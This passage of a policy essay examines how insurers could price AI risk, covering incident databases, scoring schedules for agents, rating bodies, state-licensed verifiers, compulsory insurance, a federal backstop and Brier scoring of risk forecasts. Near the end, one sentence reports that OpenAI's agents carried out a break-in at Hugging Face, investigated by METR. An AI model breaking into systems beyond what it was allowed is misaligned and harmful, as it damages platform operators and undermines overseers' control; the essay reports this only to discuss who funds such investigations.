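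| Compulsory insurance | Companies that need cover | Each insurer | Companies, then taxpayers above a limit | Victims of AI failures | Insurers lose money |

### A shared record of incidents

CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a national database of AI incidents. The database would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year, many of them about near misses that regulators would otherwise never hear about. They report because NASA removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from punishment.

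The AI version would make reporting voluntary for routine incidents and compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. A clinic could anonymously report that its chatbot had booked a patient with the wrong specialist, but it would have to report the incident if the chatbot recommended ten times the right dose and the patient died.

CSIS says the voluntary track needs no new law, which seems optimistic. NIST doesn't punish companies, so it can't promise them leniency, and CSIS itself says keeping the reports out of lawsuits would take legislation. Without that protection, the clinic's lawyer would probably advise against reporting anything.

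Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is. Suppose NIST receives 300 reports of chatbots making false promises. It wouldn't know whether 10,000 chatbots were in use or a million, or whether their owners had reported every failure or one in a hundred. NASA gives a similar warning about its own data. The reports would still help insurers learn which failures to ask about and what they cost.

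Trout and colleagues support a NIST database but also want insurers to build their own, like the cyber insurers' CyberAcuView. Each entry would describe the system, the harm, the estimated loss and any known cause. The estimated loss would be especially useful for pricing, because public incident databases rarely if ever include dollar amounts.

The preliminary list of fields for the proposed incident database leaves out a system's test results from before the incident, and the database would cover only systems that failed. To find out whether low error rates lead to fewer claims, an insurer would need the latest test result for every system it insures, including those with no claims. Insurers that require tests already have these results, so adding them should be cheap. Without them, the database would help insurers estimate the cost of claims but not predict which systems will cause them.

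Some failures would never reach either database because nobody notices them. Trout and colleagues point out that an AI agent can seem to work normally while producing plausible but wrong answers. A bookkeeping agent might misfile one invoice in 200 for a year before anyone checks.

Hardly anyone objects to collecting incident data. Even Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, want regulators to require it. But reviewers of Trout and colleagues' report worried that a form detailed enough for every industry would burden the companies that fill it in. There is evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect those customers from lawsuits, which is a good argument for making some reports compulsory.

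### Points for AI agents

Trout and colleagues also suggest a score for AI agents modelled on ISO's fire grades. It would depend on how current an agent's safeguards are, how well the company monitors it, how it performs in stress tests and how well the company governs its use of AI. They don't propose weights, so the ones below are invented.

| | Maximum points | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
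| Safeguards | 25 | 22 | 15 |
| Monitoring | 25 | 22 | 15 |
| Stress tests | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| Governance | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 70 |

System A gets the better score even though it makes four times as many errors. If the bureau doubled the weight of the stress tests to 60 points and shrank the other categories to fit, A would score 56 and B would score 80. The bureau can't know which weights are right until it compares scores with claims, so at first it would have to guess.

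A schedule would make audits easier to compare because every auditor would fill in the same form. But like other grades, the scores would only rank companies until insurers had a record of losses at each score.

Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* gives several reasons why AI has no common safety measure like a car's stopping distance. A fairness test for a chatbot might look for biased language, while one for a camera system would compare error rates across groups of people. A tool that transcribes medical notes needs to make fewer errors than one that transcribes meetings.

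Resaro, which led the work, has its own framework, the AI Solutions Quality Index, and an interest in that framework's success. Under the index, Resaro first defines what "good" means for a particular use, then chooses the tests and reports the results in a form that suits different readers. It has applied the index to a chatbot for official statistics, a legal research tool and a maritime surveillance system. Resaro's objections are much weaker against a schedule for a single use, such as customer-service chatbots.

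Thorough tests also cost too much for many small companies. Trout and colleagues would start with frequent audits and later collect some of the information automatically from model providers and cloud companies. A provider can see which version of a model a customer uses, whether the customer has turned off the content filter and how often an agent moves money. This would make the schedule cheaper to fill in, but OpenAI or Google would then be supplying evidence about the risk of its own models, and someone would need to check it.

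### A rating body between company and insurer

The most direct proposal for a common measure is Joerg Proeve's suggestion of an independent body that translates technical evidence for underwriters. Nobody seems to have published a detailed design. In a workable version, auditors would send the body their test results, insurers would send it their claims, and it would estimate each system's chance of a claim and the likely cost.

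*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes one way to estimate the quantities an insurance contract needs, using an agent's observed behaviour, where the customer uses it, and how much the customer could lose. The paper points out that most other work on AI liability and insurance takes the estimate of losses as given.

In principle, a rating body could fix every step between testing a model and pricing its risk. But its first estimates would be rough, because it would need the same records that insurers lack today.

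Payment is another difficulty. If insurers pay, the body may lean towards high estimates, which justify high premiums. A possible alternative is the assessment fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for frontier developers. An independent non-profit would run it, approve assessors and their methods, and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' association, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. That would be quick, but it would give the assessed companies a lot of influence over the rules.

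### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the state licenses to assess AI systems. Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" and a similar one by Dean Ball, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Fathom also paid for the CSIS report, which recommends IVOs.

| | Status | Who licenses verifiers | What a verified company gains |
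|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Signed June 2, 2026; pilot starts July 1, 2027 | Department of Consumer Protection | Defined weight as evidence in lawsuits |
| California (SB 813) | Signed September 9, 2026; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Government Operations Agency | A court may consider the audit |
| Ohio (HB 628) | In committee in early August 2026 | Attorney general | A presumption that it is not liable |
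| Federal draft (Great American AI Act) | Discussion draft released June 4, 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | Compliance, since large developers would have to use a verifier |

In California, no company has to hire a verifier. According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the law would have protected certified systems from liability. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

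Connecticut approved its pilot three months before SB 813, although Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) limits the pilot to five verifiers and requires an outside evaluation, which the University of Connecticut will carry out.

California asks verifiers to report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on how often the systems they assessed later caused harm. The state could license a verifier for years without learning whether its assessments predict harm. Connecticut's evaluation could test this, if the university can get loss records from verified and unverified companies.

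An insurer's first problem is not knowing what a customer's AI does or whether its safeguards exist. Licensed verifiers would help with that, but they wouldn't estimate losses. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner encourage insurers to charge less for verified systems, and thinks this would create more demand than any audit mandate now before a legislature. CSIS may be right, but the first discounts would be guesses, like AIG's 25% discount for certified companies in 1997.

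Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage debt. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies. But from 1975 the SEC decided which agencies' ratings counted, which did more to protect the agencies from competition than to keep them honest. CSIS also points out that the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar a verifier's staff from working for the companies they assess or owning shares in them, but neither rule prevents a developer from picking the most lenient of five licensed verifiers.

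The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 for different reasons. It thinks California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before it licenses anyone to do them. It also objects that the bill doesn't require verifiers to have minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The alliance would rather have companies assess their own risks, so it has an interest in fewer audits, but its complaint about weak qualifications seems fair.

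Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes remedies including peer review and publishing the results of disciplinary cases. It also proposes requiring auditors to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer enough of it. Auditors would then have a financial reason to be careful, because a bad audit could raise their premiums.

The federal draft is much stricter. It would require large developers to undergo verification by a licensed verifier within a year and every six months after that, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports licensed verifiers under another proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Fathom's article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares federal verification to a crash test of the product, with government experts deciding how much risk is acceptable.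 Congress has passed neither proposal, and California's law so far only sets up a way to approve testers.

### Compulsory insurance and a backstop

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money when they get it wrong. Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could require them to insure against catastrophes and make insurers provide the cover through a joint pool. Trout expects this arrangement to bring higher premiums and less friendly relations than a mutual would.

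For the largest losses, CSIS proposes a federal backstop modelled on the one for nuclear power. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions. If a disaster cost $60 billion and the fund held $20 billion, taxpayers would pay the remaining $39.5 billion.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but calibrate it only when loss data exist. It also wants the law to define an AI catastrophe in advance. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether the attack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

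Compulsory insurance forces someone to set a price even when the data are poor, but that price may have little to do with safety. Suppose every customer pays the same rate, the average premium of $78,125 per 2 million conversations, or about 3.9 cents each. A company's premium would then double if it doubled its use of AI but would not fall if it halved its error rate, so the company would have no reason to buy an audit.

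*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that crude insurance prices may not make companies more careful, but argues that they can still discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity, because companies have to pay today for future losses. This is a reasonable argument for compulsory insurance, but not a reason to expect that such insurance would create demand for audits.

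Catastrophe bonds could provide a market price to check AI grades against, which the grades now lack. Investors in such a bond earn extra interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If the bond pays 5 percentage points more than a safe one, investors probably put the yearly chance of losing everything below 5%. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be very informative, because developers know far more about the risk than investors do. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

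The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to grow, as one did for cyber risk. CSIS answers that, if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the government backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. That isn't quite true, because a promise of public money can make companies less careful even if the government never has to pay.

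A smaller step would be to make insurers state whether each existing policy covers AI losses. Lloyd's began requiring this for cyber losses in 2019, and CSIS wants the same for AI, as do Trout and colleagues. Companies would then know which AI losses they aren't insured against, and some would have a reason to compare AI policies.

### Trials in 2026

AIUC insures companies certified to its own standard, and its scheme comes closest to linking tests with insurance in practice. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became one of its named policyholders in February 2026. AIUC has not published results showing whether companies with better test scores make fewer claims.

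China is testing public support for insurance. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance, and they chose three regions to pilot a national system of risk reserves. Technology insurance premiums had already grown by about 44% in 2025, according to CSIS, so later growth may not be due to the guidelines. The pilot may show whether reserves increase the supply of cover, but it isn't designed to measure the risk of individual systems.

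### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a rating body gives each of ten systems a 10% chance of a claim in the next year, so it expects one claim, but four systems have a claim. If the systems are independent and the 10% estimate was right, the chance of four or more claims is about 1.3%.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

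Here $p_i$ is the forecast for a system, and $o_i$ is 1 if it had a claim and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Each of the four systems with a claim contributes $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$ and each of the other six contributes $0.01$, so the average is 0.33.

| Forecast | Expected claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every system | 1 | 0.33 |
| 50% for every system | 5 | 0.25 |
| 40% for every system | 4 | 0.24 |
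| 70% for the four that had claims, 20% for the rest | 4 | 0.06 |

The body did worse than someone who gave every system a 50% chance. The last two forecasts got the total right, but only the final one would have helped an insurer charge the riskier companies more.

If the insurer had mistakenly priced claims at $20,000 each, with the same allowances for accumulation, margin and expenses as before, it would have collected $31,250 from the ten companies and paid out $80,000.

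Four claims in one year from ten systems rated at 10% don't prove that the rating method is bad. If 78 bodies each accurately rated ten independent systems at 10%, about one of them would see four or more claims in a year by chance. The four claims might also share a cause, such as a faulty update to a model the systems have in common. In that case, the 10% could have been about right for each system, and the error would have been treating the systems as independent. If 100 independent systems with the same rating had 40 claims, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

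The body also has to decide how far to change its estimate. Suppose the 10% came from three claims in 30 system-years, meaning 30 systems observed for one year each. Adding the new results gives seven claims in 40 system-years, or 17.5%. This is a large increase, but still far below the 40% rate in the new results alone.

### Making errors easier to correct

Three claims in 30 system-years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. At a true rate of 20%, there is a 12% chance of at least four claims among ten systems. An insurer that saw this range could have held more capital or charged extra for the uncertainty, which it had no reason to do if it saw only "10%" or "grade B".

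A grade should also expire when the model behind the system changes. Trout and colleagues want model providers to supply data that include the version each customer uses, so an insurer could learn of a change at once. It could then charge the average price until the system is tested again. For system B, this would cost about $3,900 a month, enough to encourage a quick test without leaving the company uninsured.

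Several raters should work from the same records and publish their forecasts before the year begins. An insurer could then compare their scores and give more weight to the more accurate raters. Shared records let a new rater enter the market without first collecting ten years of claims, and raters can still disagree about what the records mean. The raters won't be fully independent, though, since all of them will miss a kind of failure that nobody reports.

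The company under assessment should not control the verifier's payment. California's ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but a verifier can still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable result. Even an inquiry after an accident may depend on the company's money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 in AI processing credits that METR used to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in. This doesn't show that METR was lenient, but paying for such investigations from a pooled fund would remove that concern.

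Legal privileges for a good grade need the most caution. Under Ohio's bill, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier, to overcome a verified company's protection. This would create strong demand for verification, but it could also hide mistakes in the measure, because injured people who can't win wouldn't bring the claims that might reveal those mistakes.

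If this protection stopped three of the four claims in the scoring example, the records would show one claim among ten systems, as predicted. The rating body's Brier score would improve from 0.33 to 0.09, even though the systems had done just as much harm. California's weaker rule gives companies less reason to buy an audit but preserves more of the evidence. Trout and colleagues also warn against blanket immunity in exchange for certification.

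### Wait, or start with crude measures?

There is a good case for delaying official grades. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The Business Software Alliance warns that a state could favour particular methods before anyone knows which work, and those methods would then be hard to replace.

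Trout, by contrast, points to nuclear insurance. With very little data, insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The comparison is limited because AI changes much faster than reactors do, but it shows that a rough estimate can be useful before there is a long record.

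Insurers could collect claims for five more years and still not know whether audits predict them, if nobody had recorded the audit results beforehand. Work on a database and a set of published forecasts could start now, because a bad forecast does little damage while no law or contract depends on it.

There is a much stronger case for waiting before introducing discounts set by regulators, minimum grades in contracts or protection from lawsuits. For ordinary chatbot errors, two or three years of scored forecasts might be enough to judge whether a grade justifies any of these.
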